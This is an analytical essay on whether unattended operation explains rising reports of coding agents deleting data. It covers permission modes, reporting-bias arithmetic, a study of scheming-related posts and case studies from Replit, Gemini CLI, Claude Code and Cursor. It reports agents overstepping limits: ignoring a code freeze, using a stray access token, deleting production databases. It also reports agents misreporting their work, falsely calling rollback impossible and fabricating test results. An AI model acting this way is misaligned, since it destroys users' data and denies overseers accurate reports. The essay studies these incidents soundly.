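# Does unattended operation explain the rise in reported destructive AI agent incidents?

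## What "unattended" means and what the explanation claims

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call services on a user's behalf. People use coding agents to write and repair software and to manage the servers and databases behind it. Since mid-2025, there have been many more reports of agents deleting databases, files or backups while doing this work. In one well-known case from July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a database in live use during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events.

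A common explanation for the rise is that people now let agents work without watching them. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database holding years of course data to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, though he later recovered the data. He wrote afterwards that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the general point in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." Their concerns differ somewhat, because Bengio had in mind agents that work on a problem "for hours, days", while Grigorev regretted giving up checks, which a person can do while sitting in front of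 the screen.

The answer matters because it determines the remedy. If destructive incidents are rising because nobody is watching the agents, the obvious fix is to have someone follow each run or approve risky commands. That takes up the person's time, and much of the point of an agent is to save it. If the cause lies mostly elsewhere, such as in the passwords and access rights that agents hold or in the number of people who now use them, this supervision will help little.

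### How a run proceeds

A run is one session in which an agent works on a task, from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The model receives the instruction and outputs a request for an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The agent's software, an ordinary program separate from the model, carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request, and so on. Because the model only outputs requests, the software can hold an action until a person or an automated check approves it.

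A destructive action deletes or overwrites data or systems and is hard or impossible to undo. It can look like any other step in the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorized while trying to complete a harmless task. It separates this from honest mistakes, in which the agent has the facts wrong and, for instance, takes a shared resource for a test copy. In either case, a person who saw the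 command in time could have stopped it. Whether someone sees the command before the deletion, after it or not at all depends largely on how the user has set up the run.

### How people take part

A person is most closely involved when they decide on each action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. These actions are approval-gated, meaning they cannot proceed until a person approves them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable policy. According to OpenAI, the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set. A looser policy lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and ask only when it needs to go outside it.

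*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found prompts of this kind in 15. That count includes any product that offers the prompts, even if most of its users have them switched off. The paper also explains that people switch them off because one request to reorganize a piece of code can set off dozens of prompts, and users begin to click through them.

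Approving a plan moves the user's decision to the start of the task. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits while the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, which the user accepts or sends back. Accepting it ends plan mode, and one of the options for doing so lets a second model handle later approvals. A user who picks that option has approved a goal, such as tidying up a database, but may never see the commands that carry it out.

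A standing allow-rule lets the user approve a whole class of commands in advance and see no more prompts for it. The software enforces these rules. Anthropic points out that instructions typed to the model affect what it tries to do but not what the software allows, so a user who writes "leave the database alone" has not set a rule. Some permissions come bundled with others. For example, Claude Code's accept-edits mode, meant for people who prefer to review changes afterwards, also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking. Wang and colleagues observe that permissions tend to widen over time, because each click on "always allow" adds to them and the products have no systematic way to narrow them.

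A person may also watch the agent's output and be able to interrupt, without any step waiting for approval. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move toward this arrangement. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of a study by Anthropic, reports that they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often.

Bypass mode removes the permission prompts and puts no other check in their place. Claude Code's version carries out nearly every action immediately. The exceptions include commands it recognizes as deleting the user's entire home directory. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only on isolated machines. The Codex equivalent, "full access", turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

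In auto mode, Claude Code has a second model allow or block risky actions in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer agent for Codex, which answers requests that would otherwise go to the user. These reviewers stop some dangerous actions and miss others. A user can therefore sit at the keyboard throughout a session without being asked anything. This is now the usual case with Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. It has since extended this default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

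Finally, in some runs, no person can intervene. A script may start an agent overnight, or whenever a programmer submits new code. By default, Claude Code blocks any action in a scripted run that would need approval, unless the user arranged for its approval beforehand. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also gives instructions for running the agent "fully unattended inside a container" in bypass mode, so an unattended run can be tightly restricted or hardly restricted at all.

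### Present and asked

In an attended run, a person is following along and could answer a question or stop the agent. In an unattended run, no one is available to do either. Neither definition involves approval, so an attended run may include no actions that require it.

In an invented case, Maria asks an agent to free up disk space and stays to watch. Weeks earlier she gave it permission to run any command, so it deletes a large folder named "old" in under a second without asking her. By the time she reads the command on her screen and remembers that the folder held her only backups, it is gone. A permission prompt would have given her the chance to refuse, even if she had been out at lunch, because the agent would have waited for her answer. A rule requiring people to stay with their agents would not have saved the backups.

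The usual scales of automation do not separate these two conditions. Such scales go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. This scale works well for describing products, but it does not distinguish an observer who is watching closely from one who is asleep, which is the difference that matters for the present question.

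### An accounting of reported incidents

The number of incidents that reach the public depends on how many runs take place, what share of them is unattended, how often each kind of run goes wrong, and how often a failure becomes known:

Reported incidents = N × [(1 − s) · p_a · q_a + s · p_u · q_u]

Here N is the number of runs in a period, and s is the share of them that are unattended. The per-run rate p is the share of runs that contain an unintended destructive action, and the reporting probability q is the chance that an incident becomes publicly known. The subscripts a and u stand for attended and unattended runs. The relative risk is r = p_u / p_a, so r = 3 means that unattended runs are three times as likely as attended ones to contain an unintended destructive action.

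Each of these quantities can change independently of the others. *The Agent Incident Registry* treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behavior combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. If users gave agents wider access to production systems, both per-run rates could rise without any change in s. If journalists took more interest in agent failures, q alone could rise.

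An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose that runs grow from 1 million to 10 million a year and that the unattended share doubles from 20% to 40%. One attended run in 100,000 goes wrong, r is 3, and every incident becomes known. (Any other constant reporting probability would shrink both years' totals in the same proportion.)

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
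| Runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Unattended share | 20% | 40% |
| Incidents in attended runs | 8 | 60 |
| Incidents in unattended runs | 6 | 120 |
| All incidents | 14 | 180 |

Incidents rise nearly thirteenfold. With reporting constant and equal for both kinds of run, the formula simplifies to N · p_a · q · [1 + s(r − 1)]. Growth in use multiplies incidents by 10, and the shift toward unattended runs multiplies them by about 1.29, because it raises the expression in square brackets from 1.4 to 1.8.

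### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who blame unattended operation may be making the weak claim that unattended runs are riskier than attended ones (r > 1), or the strong claim that the shift toward unattended runs explains most of the rise in reported incidents. In the example, the weak claim is true by a wide margin, but the strong claim is false because 10 million runs would still have produced 140 incidents if the unattended share had stayed at 20%.

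Most of the growth in incidents between the two years comes from a tenfold increase in runs of every sort. Someone looking only at the incidents could easily miss this and conclude that unattended operation caused the increase. Two-thirds of the later year's incidents come from unattended runs, but such runs already accounted for 6 of the 14 incidents in the earlier year.

A higher relative risk helps the strong claim only to a limited extent. With r at 10 instead of 3, the shift multiplies incidents by about 1.64. However large r becomes, the multiplier stays below 2, because the unattended share has only doubled. For the shift to match a tenfold growth in use, the share would have to grow more than tenfold. A rise from 2% to 40% would be enough, but only if unattended runs were at least 46 times as risky as attended ones. The strong claim therefore needs both a very small starting share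 and a large difference in risk, unless use has grown much less than in the example.

If a person had followed every run in the later year, and the risk had fallen to the attended rate, there would have been 100 incidents instead of 180. That reduction would be worthwhile, but the total would still be about seven times the earlier year's.

Even this assumes that r measures the effect of absence alone, which a simple comparison of attended and unattended runs would not establish. People may leave agents alone with longer jobs or wider permissions, in which case some of the extra risk would remain even if someone were watching. They may also leave agents alone mainly inside containers with nothing valuable to delete, in which case the comparison would understate the danger of absence. Published reports distort the comparison further, because they yield r multiplied by q_u / q_a. A user who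 sees a database disappear can post about it the same afternoon, while a failed overnight script may never become known outside the company that ran it.

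## How far reported incidents have risen, and how failures become public

The best evidence that reports have multiplied comes from posts on X, formerly Twitter. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for screenshots of AI systems acting against people's wishes. They identified 698 separate incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts discussing this kind of behavior grew only 1.7-fold over the same period, so increased discussion alone does not seem to explain the rise.

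The count begins three months after the Replit deletion of July 2025, so it cannot show whether reports were already rising that summer. It also covers many kinds of misbehavior besides deletion.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its users or developers intend. Because a screenshot can rarely prove scheming, they also counted "scheming-related" behavior, in which a system either acts against people's intentions or hides what it is doing. An agent that deletes valuable data against its user's wishes can count even if it hides nothing.

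The study's search picked out posts that mentioned AI, came with an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained a word or phrase suggesting misbehavior or alarm, such as "delete", "destroy" or "without permission". Over five months, it found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, then discarded the clearly irrelevant ones. The remaining 183,420 posts are the "transcripts" mentioned in the study's summary.

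A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence in a screenshot or chat log, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. Of the posts scored, 895, about one in 205, received 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event reduced these to the 698 incidents.

To test the scoring, two experts and the model rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.70 with each other and the model reached 0.77 with their consensus, so the model's scores are about as dependable as a person's. However, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so the total depends heavily on how much evidence people attach to their posts. The model had instructions to give 0 to any post without a transcript.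 If users were posting fuller screenshots in March than in October, the count would have risen even with the same number of failures.

### What the 4.9-fold rise measures

The 698 incidents include deletions of databases, user files and whole drives, but the paper gives no separate total for deletions. In other incidents, an agent made up test results, an agent published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, and a chatbot invented support tickets for months. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair.

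The count probably leaves out some deletions, because the researchers told the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which score below 5. A post about a deletion that was an honest mistake, in Anthropic's sense, may well have scored too low to be counted. The trend in deletions could therefore be steeper or flatter than the trend in the total.

Famous cases also complicate the count because many posts can describe the same event. Of the 895 high-scoring posts, 112 were about an agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw that deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. The researchers counted that event once. They were less accurate with Replit, counting five posts as five incidents because the dates spanned three months. Two of those posts appear to describe the July 2025 deletion, which happened before the study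 period. Another is a round-up of deletions by several companies' agents, and the remaining two concern the same wiped codebase. These few extra incidents hardly affect the total of 698, but the researchers individually checked only groups of three or more posts, so the count may include other retellings.

Comparing incidents with the volume of posts tests whether people had simply started talking more about AI misbehavior. Incidents rose 4.9-fold and posts rose 1.7-fold, so incidents per post rose about 2.9-fold. General complaints about AI rose only 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also estimated from the daily counts that incidents grew about 47% a month, or the equivalent of about 27% after controlling for both kinds of post.

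None of this corrects for how much agents are used. If the number of runs doubles and nothing else changes, destructive incidents double. The number of posts about AI misbehavior may barely move, because many of them concern chatbots, so incidents per post would then nearly double. Correcting for use requires the number of runs, which the researchers did not have. They name wider adoption as a possible cause of the rise, alongside more capable models, changes in how models behave and changes in what people report. Dividing by posts removes some of the change in the reporting probability, but every other term in the formula for reported incidents could still have contributed to the remaining rise.

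The comparison is a rough correction even for increased talk. It overcorrects if people are talking more because AI systems are failing more often, but corrects too little if users of coding agents in particular have become more eager to post about the agents' failures.

### Later and broader counts

The same think tank has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's rate was 9.9 incidents a day, slightly below the 10.0 a day that the study found in the month to March 12, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presented July as a new peak.

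If the observatory still counts in the same way, reports fell by about half between March and June and then climbed back. Agent use is unlikely to have halved and doubled again within five months, so something else, such as new model releases or a wave of attention on X, must be able to change these numbers a great deal. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory cautions that the counts depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to speak publicly. The same article reports that the share of cases with more serious consequences has grown, which a count of incidents cannot show.

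Older collections show a slower rise. The AI Incident Database, an archive of AI harms and near misses whose human editors review each submission, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Few of them involve coding agents. In MIT's classification of the database, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness, a category that would include many accidental deletions, shrank between 2021 and 2025.

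The database's quarterly summaries count agent incidents separately from most others. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) for February to April 2026 covers 109, including seven failures of agents and coding tools and five cyberattacks and other malicious uses of AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) for May to July covers 148 and puts agents and cybersecurity into one category of 11. Entries in these categories combined therefore fell from 12 to 11 between the two 2026 summaries, while total new entries grew by about a third.

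That is weak evidence against a rise, because the entries reflect what the editors had time to research. Yue's emails disappeared in February, but the case entered the database only in the May–July batch. Atherton warns against using clusters of entries to measure how often harms occur, but did notice "an uptick" in agent failures in the spring. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified.

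The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports in many languages. According to Stanford HAI, its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. This count, too, covers every kind of AI harm. OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's home page, calls it a "media discourse monitor" and says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Part of any rise in the count may therefore come from growth in AI news overall.

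Reports of AI misbehavior have clearly increased, but none of these series measures the growth rate of deletions by coding agents. The fivefold figure covers only screenshots on one platform over one winter.

### From a failure to a public report

A case often becomes public when a user who has lost something posts a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that people do this to find out whether others have seen the same behavior, to document it for fellow developers or to warn the public. They point out that X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably overrepresented in posts there. Other accounts repeat the post, a journalist may write about it, and an editor may then add the articles to a database. The Replit deletion appeared on X first, and the attention forced the company to update its agent.

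Very few incidents are widely shared. In the study's list of viral incidents, the deletion of Yue's emails has 112 posts and the next case has 11. The four most repeated cases all involve an agent deleting something, which suggests that people are more likely to share stories about lost data than about fabricated results.

A story spreads more easily when the victim is well known or the agent apologizes. Yue's case was also ironic, because she works on making AI systems do what people intend. After a deletion, users often ask the agent why it did that, and the model produces something like a confession. Yue's agent acknowledged that it had violated her instructions. These confessions are poor evidence of the cause because the model generates them after the fact, but they are quotable and fit in a screenshot. They may also help a post qualify for the study, since an admission of wrongdoing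 makes a mundane explanation look less plausible. An exact number of seconds probably has a similar appeal, because it fits in a headline and readers can infer from it that nobody had time to react.

News editors also choose which incidents to cover. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect coverage to favor events that are novel, emotive, or centered on a person. By that standard, an agent that deletes 15 years of family photographs is more likely to make the news than one that corrupts a configuration file, even if the file was more expensive to replace.

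One famous case can also lead people to others, though the evidence for this is indirect. Atherton describes it happening with a different subject, when reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press. The search added a group of Kosovo incidents to the incident database, some more than six months old. A journalist who has just written about a deleted database has a similar reason to look for another, and users who lost files months ago may realize that their story is worth telling. Yue's emails disappeared on February 23, during the month when the study found 319 incidents, so some of the other posts from that month may have been responses to her post.

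The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically, logged newspaper coverage of the observatory's July figures as a separate AI incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

Many other failures never become public. Developers may be unable to share a transcript that shows their employer's systems, and a firm whose backups worked has little reason to tell its customers about the failure. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's internal incident log, for example. Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe that the true rate of scheming-related behavior is almost certainly higher than in their data, but that nobody can tell by how much without the AI companies' internal monitoring data. The observatory has called on these companies to disclose serious incidents, according to The News International.

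### Are unattended failures more likely to become public?

Failures may be more likely to become public when an agent runs unattended. When nobody is there to stop the agent, one bad command can lead to many more, and greater damage attracts more attention. Owners may also find these failures less embarrassing to report than deletions they approved themselves. Journalists may prefer to cover them too, because an agent that wrecks a system while its owner sleeps matches a common fear about AI.

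Much unattended work takes place in company pipelines, where companies keep failures confidential, or in containers, where a deletion may do no harm. Someone who discovers missing data days later may blame a faulty script or a colleague instead of the agent. Unattended failures are also harder to document. A person who was watching can post the whole exchange, including any commands to stop that the agent ignored. The owner of an overnight job may have only a log file, although they can sometimes reopen the session and ask the agent for an explanation.

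Collections of social media posts seem more likely to underrepresent unattended incidents, because they depend on users who saw enough to take a good screenshot. News reports depend more on the size of the loss, so their bias could go either way. The study cannot settle the matter, because its scoring model recorded details such as the AI product, the company, the harm and the type of evidence for each post, but not whether anyone was present.

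Unequal publication rates can make the unattended share of reported incidents much higher or lower than the true share. Suppose that 1,000 destructive incidents occur, 200 of them (20%) in unattended runs. If 10% of the unattended incidents and 5% of the attended ones become public, there will be 20 unattended and 40 attended cases, so unattended runs will make up 33% of reports. If the two publication rates are swapped, there will be 10 unattended and 80 attended cases, and the unattended share of reports will be 11%.

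In general, if u is the true share of incidents that are unattended and k is the ratio of the reporting probabilities, q_u / q_a, then:

Unattended share of reports = k·u / (k·u + 1 − u)

| True unattended share of incidents | Share of reports if k = ½ | Share of reports if k = 1 | Share of reports if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Anyone who studies published cases has to infer what share of all incidents happened in unattended runs. If a third of the published cases did, the true share could be 20% or 50%, depending on whether unattended failures are twice or half as likely as attended ones to become public.

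This bias distorts the unattended share of reported incidents, but not necessarily the trend. If unattended failures have always been twice as likely to become public as attended ones, reports overstate the unattended share every year. Reports still grow at the same rate as incidents if the true share and the chance of each kind of failure becoming public stay the same.

By contrast, a general rise in publicity inflates the trend but doesn't change the unattended share of reports. If both publication rates double because journalists become more interested in agent failures of every kind, the 60 reports in the first example become 120, even though the number of incidents has not changed. The unattended share is still 33%. Retellings and searches for older cases have the same effect, as long as they favor neither attended nor unattended runs.

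Both errors occur at once if interest grows only in unattended failures. Suppose that 5% of all incidents become public at first, so that 1,000 incidents lead to 50 reports, 10 of them about unattended runs. After some alarming headlines about agents left alone overnight, 10% of unattended incidents become public, while the rate for other incidents stays at 5%. The next 1,000 incidents lead to 60 reports, 20 of them about unattended runs. The change in coverage has raised the number of reports by a fifth and the unattended share from 20% to 33%, even though people leave their agents alone no more often than before.

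## Was anyone present in the best-known deletions?

A detailed account of a single deletion can show who was there and what they saw, which a count of reports cannot. Four deletions by coding agents became especially well known between July 2025 and April 2026. The owner was watching in at least two of them, and Alexey Grigorev, whose course database Claude Code deleted, had gone along with the command. A fifth story, about a television season, may not involve an agent's mistake.

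### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with Replit's agent by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting the AI write the code. The agent then wiped the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's account.

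Lemkin had already forbidden this. He had declared a code freeze, and his file of standing instructions required the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but some of these may have been about invented data, because Lemkin's remark about them in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows a complaint about that. These were all instructions typed to a model, and the software enforced none of them. SaaStr writes that a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit's platform.

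According to the agent's later messages, the command that deleted the data was "npm run db:push", which changes a database's structure to match the code. The agent ran it without asking. In messages that 80 Level quotes, the agent wrote that the command had seemed safe because Drizzle, the tool behind it, had reported no changes. An agent's explanations of its own actions are unreliable, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted live data. It could do so because the preview and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not known either.

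It is unclear whether Lemkin was present when the agent deleted the database. In a July 18 post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he describes a long day of rewriting pages with the agent, followed by "And then — it deleted our production database", which suggests he was at his desk. But he also wondered on X whether the deletion had happened "between my last session and now". PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports that the agent told him the system had worked when he last logged in. Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that he returned to the project and found the records gone. These accounts could all be true if the agent deleted the database in the last run of the evening and Lemkin found out the next day, but none of them confirms this.

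Geeks Around Globe nevertheless presents the case as a lesson about giving AI "unsupervised access to live production environments". The access was certainly too wide, but the article's evidence does not show that nobody was watching.

Watching would probably not have saved the database, because the command took seconds, by the agent's account, and nothing stopped it. Two days later, on July 20, Lemkin's presence did not keep the agent from breaking the freeze again. It did so in their first exchange of the day, seconds after he posted that freezes were unenforceable.

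The database probably would have survived if the agent had asked Lemkin before running the command. He could have refused without understanding the command, because no changes were allowed during the freeze.

Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature, although the agent had told him this was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation had described the feature as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Replit responded to the incident by separating development databases from live ones.

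### Gemini CLI

The second case came within days. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to compare it with Claude Code. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 21, 2025. Gupta was clearly present, since he titled his account "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". The title is preserved in a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage.

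Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent replied that it could not rename the folder while working inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had succeeded.

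On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. If an agent moves files A, B and C one at a time to a missing folder called "new", the first move renames A to "new", the second overwrites it with B, and the third overwrites B with C. Gupta lost every file except the last this way, and the agent's attempts to reverse the moves failed.

Gupta had seen a plan that he could have rejected. WinBuzzer does not state whether he also approved the individual commands, but doing so would hardly have made a difference, because every command was a move he had asked for and he had no reason to suspect that the destination folder was missing. A permission prompt lets the user decide whether to run the next command but does not show whether the last one worked. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked that the folder existed before moving anything into it.

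Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes Ars Technica's description of vibe coding as working "without paying close attention to how the code works under the hood". Someone who works like that can follow every line on the screen and still miss the one that causes the damage. In this case, even an attentive programmer would have had to remember an oddity of the Windows move command to catch it.

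Several people in the Hacker News discussion described smaller deletions in sessions they were following. One gave Claude a list of tasks, and it started on a task already ticked off and deleted all the files in a source folder before the user stopped it. That user saved a copy of the project before each prompt, so the deletion did little harm. Another asked Claude to remove a single function and lost the whole file. These are anecdotes from anonymous posters, but they suggest that many attended deletions are never reported outside comment threads.

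### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club

Grigorev has given the most detailed account of any of the victims. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and manages its servers with Terraform. This program creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and lists what it has created in a "state file". The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list.

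On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he recalls that Claude Code advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file, Terraform's list of what it had already built, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform planned to build everything again.

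In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected five or six new resources and saw a plan for a hundred. Because he was running the agent in bypass mode, it began creating them before he had taken this in. His presence helped somewhat because he stopped the agent, but it had already created a number of duplicates.

The deletion happened during the cleanup. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him a list first. While it worked, he fetched the old Terraform folder from his other computer and pointed the agent to the archive. The agent unpacked it, and Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

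The agent then proposed to finish the job with `terraform destroy`, saying this would be simpler than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev wrote that the agent announced the command and he did not stop it. In the interview, he said the agent suggested the command and he thought, "Let's nuke it." In both versions he had a chance to refuse, and he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. By about 11 PM the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups were gone. He found out when he refreshed the website and it would not load.

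Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* blames "improper supervision". That is fair if it means Grigorev supervised badly, and he accepts the blame. But it would be wrong to count the case as an unattended run.

Another yes-or-no question would not have helped either. Grigorev had in effect already said yes, because he thought the state file listed only the duplicates. A list of what the command was about to remove, including the course database, would probably have stopped him. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, unless the user or agent adds an option to approve the plan automatically. His timeline attributes the loss to "a Terraform auto-approve command", so Terraform seems not to have asked him to confirm a list that included the database.

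AWS still held a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours later. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. He wrote afterwards that he no longer let agents execute Terraform commands, and that the agent drafted a plan, which he reviewed and ran himself.

### Cursor and PocketOS

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and its backups. The founder's post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), says the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

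*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes the steps that led to the deletion. The agent was working on staging, a test copy of the system, when its credentials did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token gave far more access than the task needed, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and the backups. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

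Neither account states whether anyone was following the run or whether the agent asked first. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for most people to react even if they are watching, so its speed doesn't show whether anyone was present. The founder writes that the agent's "confession" listed the safety rules it had broken, so some rules existed, but does not say whether any of them forbade deleting a volume. The agent presumably assumed that the volume belonged to staging.

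Nobody can interrupt a single request once it has been sent, but an alert watcher might have stepped in earlier, when the agent went looking for another credential. Asking for approval would probably have prevented the deletion if the agent had named the live volume or said where the token came from. If it had asked to delete "the staging volume", it might well have received approval, as Grigorev's agent did.

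Kaya and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the first half of this story. They gave agents built on small models limited rights to a database and planted an administrator's credential in one of its tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most of them never came across it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, so this behavior is not rare, at least for that model.

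### A Swedish television season

One headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They compared 253 reports of agent incidents with the most detailed source they could find for each, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's account. They corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, date or model name, and found that two, including the television story, conflicted with their sources. The deletion may have been a person's mistake rather than an agent's, so it cannot count as evidence about unattended agents.

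### The cases side by side

| | Replit | Gemini CLI | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Television season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a person following the run? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with divided attention | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did the agent put the fatal action to them? | No | It proposed the plan; single commands not stated | Yes, in conversation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Had they forbidden it? | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for anything in production | Safety rules existed; wording not stated | Not stated |
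| What was the false assumption? | The command would change nothing | The new folder existed | The state file listed only duplicates | Not stated; probably that the volume belonged to staging | Not stated |
| How long did the damage take? | Seconds, by the agent's account | Not stated | Not stated | 9 seconds | Not stated |
| Did the owner get the data back? | Yes | No | Yes, after about 24 hours | Yes | Not stated |
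| Would a person at the keyboard have prevented it? | Probably not | No | No | Probably not | Cannot be judged |
| Would a question have prevented it? | Probably | Probably not | Only with a list of what would go | Probably, if it named the live volume | Cannot be judged |

Gupta and Grigorev were both present when agents deleted things, and neither saw the danger in time. Anyone who attributes the rise in deletions to people leaving their agents unattended has to account for these exceptions, which are two of the most famous cases.

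In three cases the owner shared the agent's mistaken belief. Lemkin did not know that his two databases were actually the same database, Gupta did not know that the folder was missing, and Grigorev did not know that his state file had changed. Having a person watch the agent adds little when both rely on the same misleading evidence.

The cases also suggest that typed prohibitions are unreliable. Kaya and colleagues note that the instructions given to the agent failed to stop it in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions. Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent only to suggest which emails to delete. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent lost that instruction before the deletion, when it compacted its context, which means shortening the record of a long session so that the model can go on working.

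The cases cannot provide a rate of deletions per run. Many quieter deletions never become public, and even a complete list would not be enough without the number of attended and unattended runs. Suppose half of all deletions happened in unattended runs. If half of all runs were unattended, the two kinds of run would be equally risky. If only 5% were unattended, those runs would be 19 times as risky as attended ones.

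### What happens when the incidents are run again

A reader on the FreeBSD forum doubted the PocketOS story and suggested recreating it in a sandbox with fake production data as bait. Wang, Alam and colleagues have done roughly this for 96 other agent incidents in ROGUE-AI, a project that covers both accidents and attacks on agents. Among the incidents that met their criteria, those without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

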